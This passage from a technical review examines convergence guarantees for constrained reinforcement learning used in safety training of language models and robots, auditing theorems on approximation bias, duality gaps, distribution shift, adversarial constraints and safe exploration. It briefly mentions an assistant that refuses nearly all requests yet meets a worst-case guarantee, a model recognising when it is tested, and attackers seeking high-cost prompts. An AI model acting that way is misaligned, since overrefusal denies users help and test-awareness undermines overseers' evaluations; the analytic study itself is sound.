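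Suppose the bold option is worth 0.3 more than average in one of the two decisions the network confuses, and 0.1 less than average in the other. If both decisions count equally, the closest shared adjustment is 0.1, which is off by 0.2 in each. The mean squared error is 0.04, and more training or data won't reduce it.

Theorems for networks and other restricted policies often require two further conditions. The first, *compatible function approximation*, means that a weighted sum of the derivatives of the action's log-probability with respect to the policy's weights can approximate the advantages well. The second is a *non-degenerate Fisher matrix*. The Fisher matrix measures how much the policy changes when the weights move a little, and CPO uses it to approximate the KL divergence. It is non-degenerate if moving the weights a given small distance in any direction changes the policy by at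 least some fixed amount.

The ReLU example fails this condition too, since moving the weights in some directions doesn't change the policy. Nearly deterministic policies also come close to failing it. For a choice between two responses, described by its log-odds, the Fisher matrix is the single number p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the risky response. It falls from 0.25 when p is one half to about 0.000001 when p is one in a million, so the policy gets closer to failing the condition as it gets safer.

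Lu and colleagues compare what the last-iterate theorems require in this setting. They add work by Mondal and Aggarwal (2026) to the methods from their comparison for the tabular case. A "log-linear" policy gives each action a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features. For a language model, this would mean training only the last layer and freezing the rest of the network. The entries leave out constants, and "coverage" again means that training can start in every state.

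| Result | Policies | Rate | Bias allowed for accuracy ε | Bias at ε = 0.1 | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Log-linear | 1/ε⁶ | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | Coverage |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | Log-linear | 1/ε⁶ | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | Compatible features, one constraint |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | General | 1/ε⁴ | ε⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | Compatible features, non-degenerate Fisher matrix, one constraint |
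| Montenegro and colleagues | General | 1/ε⁶ | No order given; the bias depends on a Fisher constant | | Coverage, compatible features, non-degenerate Fisher matrix |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | Log-linear | 1/ε³·⁵ | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | |

For an accuracy of 0.1, the strictest row allows a bias of only 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. That accuracy is not demanding when the total reward can reach 10, as it can for the hospital robot. The dual descent result of Lu and colleagues relaxes the bias limit to 10⁻⁴ and drops the other conditions. If the bias is a mean squared error, as it usually is, the typical error in an advantage can then be about 0.01.

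In practice a developer has a network with a given bias, so it is more useful to read the table from bias to error. With a bias of 0.01, the smallest error the theorems can guarantee is about 0.32 under the ε⁴ requirement, 0.46 under ε⁶, 0.56 under ε⁸ and 0.75 under ε¹⁶. Longer training doesn't lower these limits, and halving the error under the ε⁴ requirement takes a network with a sixteenth of the bias.

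The table also has no row for a language model trained in the usual way. The log-linear results apply only when just the last layer is trained. The two results for general policies require a non-degenerate Fisher matrix, and Lu and colleagues note that even log-linear policies lack one.

Ding and colleagues cite a more hopeful 2019 result by Wang and colleagues that natural gradient methods reach the global optimum when the network is very wide, though for problems without constraints. Very large networks may behave enough like tables for the bias to be negligible, but nobody can tell that from the number of weights.

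### The duality gap of a language model

Similar results exist for language models. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that the constrained problem has no duality gap over the space of all possible policies if Slater's condition holds. The best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier has an exponential formula. The one-shot method uses this formula to find the right multiplier before any training, then trains the model once with that multiplier.

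If the trained network can't match the formula's policy, that Lagrange multiplier may be wrong for the network. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that one-shot methods don't reach the optimum in the model's parameter space, and that ordinary primal-dual methods often fail to converge. Their method alternates between training the model with the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. They prove that this kind of method finds an optimal constrained policy "up to an LLM parametrization gap".

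*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains a language model to write database queries, has a similar theorem. The parametrisation gap bounds the difference between the constrained problem and the version that replaces its constraints with weighted penalties, so if the gap is zero, the difference is too.

These theorems show that the network's non-convexity doesn't undermine duality as long as the network can closely approximate every policy. A more expressive model can therefore make the method sounder. But a developer can't measure the approximation gap, because it compares the network with every possible policy on every possible prompt. The theorems also concern the best weights for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, which training still has to find. Li and colleagues point out that in Zhang and colleagues' method, the training step at each value is itself a non-convex problem, which an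 algorithm solves only approximately.

### Auditing one theorem

Li and colleagues try to close this gap with a theorem about the weights that training actually ends with. When the policy can be any distribution over responses, their optimistic method converges to the solution at a geometric rate. A corollary extends the result to networks:

KL(π*, πₜ) + ‖λ* − λₜ‖² ≤ A ρᵗ⁻¹ + 2 (1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ) × R

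The left-hand side is the distance from the solution. Because A is a constant and ρ is below 1, the first term on the right vanishes as training goes on, but the residual R does not. The corollary has six assumptions.

| Assumption | For a language model |
|---|---|
| Some setting of the weights meets every constraint with room to spare | Plausible: a model that refuses most requests might do |
| Rewards are bounded | Easy to arrange by clipping the scores |
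| The set of allowed weights is closed and convex | Easy to arrange |
| Every response has a probability of at least p_min | True for a suitable p_min, but it is extremely small |
| A small change in the weights changes the log-probabilities by at most C times as much, on average | Plausible within a bounded region, with C unknown |
| Each update lands within u of the exact update, on average, adding up the errors in all the weights | Depends on u |

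The proof assumes that the set of *policies* is convex, which is stronger than the corollary's assumption that the set of weights is convex. For example, the network that confuses two decisions has a convex set of weights, because its x can take any value in an interval. But if we treat each trip as a single response, the network can't produce the average of "always take the corridor" and "always hurry through the ward".

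The proof assumes that moving slightly from the best policy in the set towards any other member can't improve the objective. This requires the set to be convex, so that the policies along the way are also in it. If they lie outside the set, they may well be better than the best policy in it, and then the inequality fails.

A second step in the proof has a similar problem. It equates the best policy in the set with the result of an exact natural-gradient step. Li and colleagues show that the two are the same for a tabular policy, but they generally differ for a network because the natural gradient relies on a local approximation to the KL divergence. The update error u covers sampling noise and numerical error, and Li and colleagues write that it can be made arbitrarily small with large enough batches. But larger batches can't remove the difference between a gradient step and the best policy,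 just as they can't remove the approximation bias in the theorems that Lu and colleagues compare. The proof as written therefore holds for a tabular policy but not for a general network.

### Putting numbers into the residual

Suppose that someone repairs both steps and the corollary holds as stated. Its residual is

R = (g + m ln(1/p_min)) √(2Cu/p_min) + m (1 + 1/p_min) Cu/p_min

where g is the largest combined reward and 1/m is the step size for the policy. The last term grows as 1/p_min².

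In this model, each action is a whole response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁰. Their probabilities sum to 1, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁰, and p_min can't be larger than that.

If g, m and C are all 1, the last term of R is about 10¹⁸⁰ × u, and the bound on the distance includes at least twice that. The KL divergence on the left cannot exceed ln(1/p_min), which is about 207. The theorem can therefore constrain the policy only if the update error u is below roughly 10⁻¹⁷⁸.

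That error is a sum over all the weights. In a model with seven billion weights, an error of one billionth in each adds up to 7. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so an error of 10⁻¹⁷⁸ would in practice mean no error.

Twenty tokens is only about a sentence, and for responses of 500 tokens, p_min is at most about 10⁻²²⁵². Li and colleagues allow the set of responses to exclude those that a filter blocks, which can raise p_min, but not enough. Even if a filter left only ten possible tokens at each of 20 steps, p_min could be no higher than 10⁻²⁰, and the update error would still have to be below about 2 × 10⁻³⁹.

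### Does an empty bound matter?

This worst-case bound is probably far too pessimistic. The proof twice replaces a ratio between two policies' probabilities with its largest possible value, 1/p_min, but successive policies in a real training run tend to be much closer together than that value implies. An analysis based on typical ratios might give a residual not much larger than the update error itself. The result for unrestricted policies has no residual, which is a good reason to expect that anticipating the next step will reduce oscillation in networks too.

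The experiments support that expectation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Their method's final policies met the constraint, while the plain primal-dual method ended with worse safety scores. On test prompts, their method scored higher for both helpfulness and safety. It also trained more stably at the deliberately large step sizes used in these runs.

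However, the algorithm in the experiments isn't quite the one in the theorem:

| | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy update | Natural gradient | Clipped updates in the style of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) |
| Price update | Steps in λ, cut off at zero | Steps in the logarithm of λ |
| Anticipation | Trial steps for both policy and price | An extrapolated gradient for the price |
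| Measure of success | Distance from the true solution | Average scores from the reward and cost models used in training |

PPO and the natural gradient both limit how much the policy changes in one step, so Li and colleagues argue that PPO is a reasonable stand-in. But the proof depends on the exact form of the update. It also matters that the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the constraint, is updated through its logarithm. A step in the logarithm scales the multiplier instead of adding to it, so the same step changes a multiplier of 0.01 about a hundred times less than a multiplier of 1. If the multiplier has fallen close to zero when the model starts to violate the constraint, the multiplier will take longer to recover.

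Evaluating with the training models, as in the last row, is the right way to test whether the algorithm solves the constrained problem it was given, since those models define the problem. It can't show whether the responses are safer, because any harm the cost model fails to detect in training will also go undetected in the evaluation.

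## What if the world changes after training?

The convergence theorems so far, for both tables and networks, assume stationarity, which means that the CMDP stays the same throughout training and in use. A language model's starting states are prompts, so stationarity requires people to keep asking the same kinds of questions, in the same proportions, as in the training set.

The hospital robot's world could change gradually, as the ward fills up over a winter, or overnight, when builders close the corridor. People could also change it in response to the robot. For example, visitors might notice that the robot always gives way and start stepping out in front of it. An algorithm that keeps learning can catch up with gradual change, or with an occasional sudden change, if the world then stays the same for long enough. That stability isn't guaranteed when people respond to the robot, because they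 may change their behaviour just as the algorithm has adapted.

### How much change a learner can follow

Theorems about drift need a measure of how far the world moves. The usual one is the variation budget B, which Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, define as

B = Σₖ Σₕ ( max |rₖ₊₁ − rₖ| + max |cₖ₊₁ − cₖ| + max ‖Pₖ₊₁ − Pₖ‖₁ )

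where k counts episodes, h counts the steps within an episode, and each maximum is over states and actions. If the chance of a collision on the shortcut rises from 0.2 to 0.5, that uses 0.3 of the budget, whether it takes a winter or a night. The budget therefore covers both drift and sudden change. It also counts changes that cancel out. If the chance rises by 0.3 every morning and falls again every night, the robot uses 0.6 a day for as long as it runs. (The designers can avoid this by adding the time of day to the robot's state, which makes the cycle part of a fixed world.)

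Old data become misleading after the environment changes, so these algorithms discard them. The algorithm in Ding and Lavaei (2023), *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, restarts at regular intervals, discarding its old estimates and returning to a policy that picks actions at random. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) still describes variation budgets, combined with restarts or sliding windows of recent data, as a dominant line of work.

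We can roughly estimate how often to restart by balancing two errors. Suppose the run has M episodes, the world changes by a total of B over the run, and the algorithm keeps W episodes of data at a time. Estimates from W episodes have an error of about 1/√W, and the world's change during those episodes adds an error of about BW/M. A longer window reduces the first error but increases the second, and the two are equal when W = (M/B)^(2/3). Ding and Lavaei use this window for finite problems, apart from factors for the size of the problem. The error per episode is then about (B/M)^(1/3), which adds up to about M^(2/3) B^(1/3) over the run.

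Their theorem has the same form, bounding both the total violation and the dynamic regret, which is the total reward lost relative to each episode's best safe policy. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and problem size. The bounds in the Ding and Lavaei rows assume a known Slater gap that holds in every episode, and their budget also counts changes in the best policy.

| Result | Dynamic regret | Total violation | Regret bound if B grows in proportion to M |
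|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, finite problems | M^(2/3) B^(1/3) | M^(2/3) B^(1/3) | M |
| Ding and Lavaei, linear features | M^(3/4) B^(1/3) | M^(3/4) B^(1/3) | M^(13/12) |
| Wei and colleagues, finite problems, known budget | M^(4/5) B^(1/3) | Zero for large enough M | M^(17/15) |
| Wei and colleagues, finite problems, unknown budget | M^(8/9) B^(1/3) | Zero for large enough M | M^(11/9) |

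If the world moves by a fixed total amount, the average error per episode tends to zero in every row. The last column is for a world that keeps moving at a steady rate, so B = bM. In the rough calculation, the error per episode is then b^(1/3), however long the run is. A movement of 0.001 per episode leaves an error of about 0.1, and to reduce that error tenfold, the world would have to move a thousand times more slowly.

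The factors missing from the table make this worse. With 20 states, five actions, five steps per episode, a Slater gap of 1 and b = 0.001, the first row's bound on violation is about 70 per episode. No episode can violate the limit by more than 5, so the bound rules nothing out.

The zero violation in the rows for Wei and colleagues is also conditional. When the budget B is known, the number of episodes must exceed a quantity proportional to B^(5/3). If B grows in proportion to the number of episodes, that quantity eventually exceeds the number of episodes, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with a budget of just 1 and a limit of 0.3, by the theorem's constants, the robot that makes one trip per episode would need about 10⁴⁰ trips before the guarantee applied. In a simulated grid world, their algorithm met its constraint after far less training, while two methods designed for simpler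 settings did not.

Someone also has to know B before the run starts. Wei and colleagues remove this requirement by trying several guesses for B and favouring those that earned reward within the limit, which raises the exponent from 4/5 to 8/9.

All these results use weak violation, which lets cautious episodes offset reckless ones. This matters in practice after a restart, when the one-trip robot takes the shortcut half the time, against a limit of 0.3. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) instead tracks how much of the permitted cost remains and converts it into limits on the next decisions. This stops a system from running up early violations that only later caution, which may never come, would offset.

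### An opponent who responds

Variation budgets don't help against someone who can change the costs at will, because that person can use up any budget. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove that no algorithm can then keep both regret and violation sublinear. They measure regret against the best fixed policy that would have met the limit on average over the whole run.

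The proof uses a game in which two players each have two choices. We can think of it as a robot choosing a route each day while an opponent decides how busy the ward is. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. The robot's average cost must not exceed zero, so a negative cost on one day can offset a positive cost on another.

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Reward 1, cost −1 | Reward 1, cost 1 |
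| Corridor | Reward 0, cost −1 | Reward −1, cost −1 |

If half the days turn out to be busy, always taking the shortcut gives an average cost of zero and a reward of 1 a day. The opponent can stop the robot from ever matching this. It sends busy days while the robot has taken the shortcut on more than three quarters of all days so far. When the share falls to three quarters or less, it sends as many quiet days as it has just sent busy ones, and then starts again.

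If the share never falls that far, every day is busy and the average cost stays above 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the total violation grows in proportion to time. If the share does fall, the robot has taken the corridor on at least a quarter of the days up to that point. The quiet days that follow can't outnumber the days before them, so when they end, the robot has still taken the corridor on at least an eighth of all days so far. Its average reward is at most 7/8, while the benchmark is 1 because exactly half the days have been busy. This happens again and again, and each time the robot's total reward is below the benchmark total by at least an eighth of the number of days so far.

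Mannor and colleagues also work out the highest average reward that an algorithm can guarantee under a single constraint. In this game, when half the days are busy, that reward is 0.5 instead of 1.

The benchmark is somewhat unfair to the robot. Regret compares the robot with other policies on the days that occurred, and ignores how the opponent would have reacted to those policies. Against this opponent, a robot that took the shortcut every day would never have had a quiet day, so a safe reward of 1 was never available.

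### Giving up most of the reward

Since both totals can't be sublinear, algorithms for this setting protect the constraint and give up reward. Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2023), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, gave the first such guarantee for CMDPs. Their algorithm has to see the reward and cost of every possible action after each episode. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback*, need only those of the actions the system took. Their total violation is of order √T after T episodes, and the guaranteed reward is, up to a constant factor, a fraction

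ρ / (ρ + H)

of the best reward in hindsight. H is the number of steps in an episode, and ρ is the margin by which some single policy meets every constraint in every episode, whatever the opponent does.

The fraction comes from mixing two policies. At the start of each episode, follow the best policy in hindsight with probability ρ/(ρ + H), and otherwise follow the policy with the margin ρ. In the worst episode the best policy exceeds the limit by at most H, while the safe one stays at least ρ below it. The expected excess is at most

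[ρ/(ρ + H)] × H − [H/(ρ + H)] × ρ = 0

so the mixture is within the limit in every episode, and it collects at least that fraction of the best reward (if rewards are never negative). An algorithm can compete with this mixture without knowing it in advance.

With a margin of 1 and a horizon of 100 steps, the fraction is 1/101, or about 1%. An assistant that helps with one request in a hundred and refuses the rest would satisfy such a guarantee. Even the largest possible margin, ρ = H, guarantees only half. These are worst cases, and an algorithm may earn much more if nobody is working against it. Stradi and colleagues also show that both totals can be of order √T if the benchmark is a policy that meets the limit in every episode. In the game above, that benchmark takes the shortcut half the time and earns 0.25 a day when half the days are busy, so it is much easier to match.

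The margin ρ corresponds to the Slater gap, and recent work has reduced the dependence on it. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps total violation of order √T even if no policy satisfies the constraints with a margin. If the constraints come from a fixed distribution, regret and strong violation are also of order √T. If an adversary chooses the constraints, the reward guarantee still depends on a margin and is a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, where ρ is now the margin at the worst single step. A margin of 0.01 per step again gives about 1%, and with no margin the guaranteed reward is zero.

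The violation bound also has large constants. With 20 states, five actions, five steps per episode and a 1% chance of failure, the bound drops below the largest possible violation only after about 750 million episodes.

Most real settings lie between a fixed world and a fully hostile one. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, study this case for problems with a single state. They measure the corruption C, the total distance of the constraints from some fixed version. If the algorithm sees the outcome of every option, regret and strong violation are both of order √T + C. When someone tampers with a constant share of the rounds, C grows in proportion to T and the average violation no longer tends to zero, but less tampering gives a proportionally smaller bound. This is more useful than a guarantee that fails completely,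 although it still assumes Slater's condition.

The stricter guarantee, that every policy used during training meets the limit, has so far required a more stable environment. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) proves that this guarantee holds with high probability while the rewards change arbitrarily. However, the transition probabilities must stay fixed, the costs must come from one fixed distribution, and the learner must start with a policy known to be safe.

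### A bound for a model that has stopped learning

The algorithms above keep learning and observe costs after every episode. But developers often freeze a language model before release, and nobody labels most of its conversations for harm. For a frozen model, the relevant question is how much its expected cost can rise when the prompts change.

Let C(x) be the model's expected cost on prompt x, between 0 and c_max. Let D be the distribution of prompts in training and D′ the distribution in use. The increase in expected cost is

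Σₓ [D′(x) − D(x)] C(x) ≤ c_max Σₓ [D′(x) − D(x)]₊ = c_max × TV(D, D′)

The inequality follows from dropping the prompts that have become rarer and assuming the maximum cost for those that have become more common. The last sum is the total-variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no prompts in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any set of prompts.

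Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1, any other response has a cost of 0, and training has reduced the expected cost to 0.001. After release, 2% of prompts are of a kind that never occurred in training, while the rest are distributed as before. The distance between the old and new prompt distributions is 0.02, so the expected cost could be as high as 0.021. On a million prompts a day, that means up to 21,000 harmful responses instead of 1,000. The bound is nearly exact, because if every prompt of the new kind led to harm, the total would be 20,980. The bound guarantees that harm at most doubles only if the distance is at most 0.001.

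The new prompts may be harmless, in which case the bound is far too pessimistic. But a convergence proof can't show whether they are, because the training cost is an average over D and contains no information about prompts outside it.

Nor can a developer easily establish that the distance is small. Two large samples of conversations will have few exact prompts in common even if they come from the same distribution, so counting matches doesn't work. A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart gives a *lower* bound. If it flags 30% of prompts from users and 5% of those from training, the distance is at least about 0.25. The guarantee needs an upper bound, and a classifier that finds no difference may simply have missed it. (A model that recognises when it is being tested has found such a difference for itself.)

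### New tools, new weights and new behaviour

The same calculation works for an agent that uses tools if we compare whole sequences of events instead of prompts. Changes in the tools then add up across steps. If the results a tool returns differ from those in training by a distance of 0.001 at each step, 100 steps can add 0.1 to the total distance. If each failure counts as 1, that allows up to ten more failures per hundred tasks, even if the users and their requests stay the same.

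Small changes of this kind do affect agents. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) used 355 tasks in GitLab, Magento and WordPress to test web agents that reuse learned procedures. They kept the goals and success criteria fixed and changed only the conditions, by using a different version or theme of the site, rearranging a page, or adding pop-ups that blocked the next click. Success rates fell, and the pop-ups did the most damage. The benchmark measures whether agents finish their tasks, not whether they cause harm, but it shows that a change in transitions alone can make a learned policy less effective.

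Chen and colleagues also prove a regret bound for an idealised agent that learns from a sliding window. The bound grows as K^(2/3) (V + 1)^(1/3) for K episodes and total variation V, so it guarantees that average regret tends to zero only if the variation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Their practical agent uses a different method, because real web agents work with pages and language instead of a finite table of states.

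Later fine-tuning changes the policy instead of the prompts. The same derivation bounds the extra cost by c_max times the average distance between the old and new models' responses to a prompt. This bound is rarely useful, because two models that give the same advice in different words can have a distance close to 1. A developer who fine-tunes a model for a new purpose therefore has to establish its safety again, even if the original training converged perfectly.

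A low average cost can hide the model's failures on adversarial prompts. If attackers send 0.1% of all prompts and every attack succeeds, the expected cost in the example above rises only from 0.001 to about 0.002. Attackers also look for the prompts with the largest C(x), so the inequality's assumption that new prompts incur the maximum cost becomes realistic. When a successful prompt spreads online, its share of the traffic grows, which raises the average cost.

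Finally, a system can change the data it later receives. Suppose patients in the crowded ward grow careless as they get used to the robot, so the expected cost of one shortcut is 1 + p when the robot takes it on a share p of its trips. Engineers who measured the cost before the robot arrived would have found a value of 1. With a limit of 0.3 per trip, they would have trained the robot to p = 0.3. In use, the expected cost per trip is 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39, which is 30% over the limit, even though training found the right policy for the cost they measured.

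Retraining on the new data changes p to 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. The patients become a little more careful, and the cost falls to 0.28. After a few more rounds, p settles near 0.24, where the cost equals the limit. But if people react more sharply, the cost can swing back and forth across the limit with each round of retraining, without settling. The same can happen when other learning agents react to the policy.

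## How much data does the proof need, and is it safe to collect?

Even if its environment never changes, an algorithm has to learn what each action leads to. Convergence theorems make different assumptions about how it gathers that data, and some ways of gathering it put people at risk.

### Four kinds of access

The table runs from the strongest assumption to the weakest.

| What the theorem assumes | What the algorithm can do | For a language model |
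|---|---|---|
| Exact expectations | Compute any policy's expected reward and cost | Out of reach: each prompt has about 10⁹⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens |
| A simulator | Request a random next state for any state and action, as often as it likes | Easy for text the model writes, hard for people's replies |
| Independent episodes | Start where the environment starts and live with what follows | Conversations with real users, or an agent's tasks in live systems |
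| A fixed dataset | Learn only from existing records | Logs of past conversations |

Theorists call the simulator a "generative model", a term unrelated to generative AI. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) notes that most reinforcement learning theory doesn't assume this freedom, but that a language model offers it. The state is a partial sentence, and a developer can have the model continue from any partial sentence.

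Developers have less of this freedom when a conversation includes someone else's replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), which covers conversations of several turns, treats the person's reply as a random event. A developer can restore the transcript but still needs a person, or a stand-in, to answer it. If the stand-in is another language model, the theorem applies to conversations with that model rather than with people. Agents pose a similar problem, because restoring a test server doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

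A fixed dataset, or a model that generates its own training data, is useful only if it has coverage. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures coverage by the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives a response and the probability that the reference model does. If the best policy gives a certain response half the time and the reference model gives it one time in a million, the ratio is 500,000, which is roughly how many responses one has to draw from the reference model to get a good one.

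Foster and colleagues prove that when only a model's last layer is trained, an algorithm must, in the worst case, generate a number of responses at least on the order of this ratio or exp(R_max/β), whichever is smaller. R_max is the largest reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the exponential is about 490 million. Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of responses that people have to judge, but not the number the model has to generate. The most popular training methods learn from whatever the model happens to produce, without deliberate exploration.

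### The price of strict safety

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, work out how many simulator queries an algorithm needs to find a policy within ε of the best safe reward. Under "relaxed feasibility", the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under "strict feasibility", it may not exceed the limit at all. With S states, A actions and a Slater gap of ζ, the numbers of queries are, apart from constants and logarithms:

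relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²)

The relaxed count is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The strict count has a proven matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

The strict formula follows from the relaxed one. To be sure of staying within the limit, an algorithm must aim below it by at least its error in estimating the cost. Each unit of this margin can reduce the reward by as much as the best Lagrange multiplier, which is at most 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε of reward, the algorithm therefore needs an estimation error of at most ε(1 − γ)ζ. Substituting this bound for ε in the relaxed formula gives the strict one.

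Suppose the hospital robot's map has 1,000 positions with four actions in each, γ is 0.9, and ε is 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible reward.

| Requirement | Order of simulator queries |
|---|---|
| Relaxed, any Slater gap | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Strict, ζ = 10 (the largest possible) | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Strict, ζ = 1 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Strict, ζ = 0.1 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Strict, ζ = 0.01 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

Relaxed feasibility is less useful when the limit is low. If the limit is 0.01, a violation of 0.1 is ten times the limit. Keeping the violation to a tenth of the limit requires an ε of 0.001, which takes 4 × 10¹² queries. A developer who already knows a strictly safe policy can use it without collecting more data. The large data requirement comes from finding a policy that is both strictly safe and close to the best.

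The amount of data needed for strict feasibility depends on ζ even without discounting or a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same factor of 1/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility with long-run averages. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm restricted to independent episodes of H steps needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. These are the earlier formulas with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

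At ten steps per trip, the queries in the table can be converted to trips. At one trip a minute, the relaxed count would take about 760 years, and the strict count for ζ = 0.1 about 7.6 million years. These are worst-case figures for a robot that can't apply what it learns in one part of a corridor to the next. Real robots do generalise, so the tabular theorem doesn't cover them.

The formulas are impractical for text because there are too many states. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the state is the content of the model's context window, so the number of states is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the window's length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a window of 20 tokens, the number of state-action pairs, SA, is about 4 × 10⁹⁴. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) tries to avoid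 counting states by assuming that transitions and rewards are linear in a set of known features, but that assumption is hard to check for a language model.

Vaswani and colleagues also assume that the reward and cost functions are known and the transitions are not, so the samples in their theorem are for learning the transitions. A language model's developer already knows the transitions exactly, because each new token is added to the end of the sequence. The developer doesn't know the cost function, and learning it takes human judgement.

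### Why the first episode needs a safe policy

Liu, Li and Yang's strict guarantee covers the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. During training, the algorithm deliberately underestimates the cost of actions it has rarely tried. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a real ward, patients bear the risk of the robot's early mistakes. Keeping every policy within the limit from the first episode on is a harder problem, called safe exploration.

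*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes the basic obstacle with the "Heaven or Hell problem". An agent has two actions, one with an unboundedly good result and one with an unboundedly bad result. Nothing indicates which is which, so the agent can only guess. More computing power or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the agent can only find out by trying an action, which might be catastrophic.

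The same reasoning shows why zero violation requires a safe policy at the start. The algorithm has no data before the first episode, so it must choose its first policy from prior knowledge alone. To guarantee that this policy is safe in every environment the algorithm might face, the designers must already know one that is safe in all of them.

The policy also needs some slack. Suppose a known policy has an expected cost of c⁰ against a limit of d, and no policy can cost more than H in an episode. With probability p, the algorithm tries something unknown instead. The expected cost stays within the limit, whatever the unknown policy does, if

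p ≤ (d − c⁰) / (H − c⁰)

If a robot makes ten trips a day and its corridor policy has zero cost, p can be 0.3 when the limit is 3, but only 0.003 when the limit is 0.03. If the known policy has no slack, p is zero, and the robot can't try anything whose cost might be higher.

Zero violation still refers only to expected cost, so it allows an untested route that injures someone on every trip, as long as the robot rarely takes it. Liaw and Plaut point out that zero-violation results generally assume that the harm in any one step is bounded and that the slack is known. If the possible harm has no upper bound, the permitted p is zero.

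### Zero violation and bounded violation

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives one algorithm for designers who know a strictly safe policy and another for designers who know only that such a policy exists.

The first algorithm begins by repeating the known policy. After each episode it computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost, which is high at first because there are few data. Once the estimate falls below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit, the algorithm starts choosing among all policies whose pessimistic cost estimates are within the limit, and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. With high probability, no policy it runs exceeds the limit. The initial phase is necessary because, as *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*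 (2025) notes, early estimates can be so pessimistic that no policy's estimated cost is within the limit.

The second algorithm is given the lowest achievable cost, but not a policy that achieves it. Like FlexDOME, it tightens the limit by a shrinking margin. Total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, but this is only weak violation, and the constant is large. With 20 states, five actions, five steps per episode and a slack of 1, its leading term is about 125 million, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. That equals the total cost of 25 million episodes in which every step has the maximum cost.

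In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) reduce the bound on lost reward for the first kind of algorithm by a factor of √(SH), where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps per episode. For 20 states and five steps, that is a factor of 10, so the bound guarantees the same average loss after about a hundredth as many episodes. They still assume a known safe policy, which they call necessary because the agent starts with no information.

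Other papers make different assumptions about what the designers know. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows that zero violation is still possible if the designers know a strictly safe policy but not its cost, because the algorithm can estimate the cost cautiously. If they don't know the policy either, the algorithm has to find one first, and the guarantee weakens to a constant bound on total violation.

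Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain the safe policy from a simulator or existing data and use it as a fallback. Before each action, their algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the fallback. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback takes over immediately. For instance, if the limit is 3, the cost so far is 2.2 and the estimate is 0.9, the sum is 3.1 and the fallback takes over. The algorithm tries riskier behaviour only inside a learned model of the world. Experiments in simulation and on physical hardware support the guarantee, but the proof requires the fallback to be safe in every version of the world consistent with the prior data.

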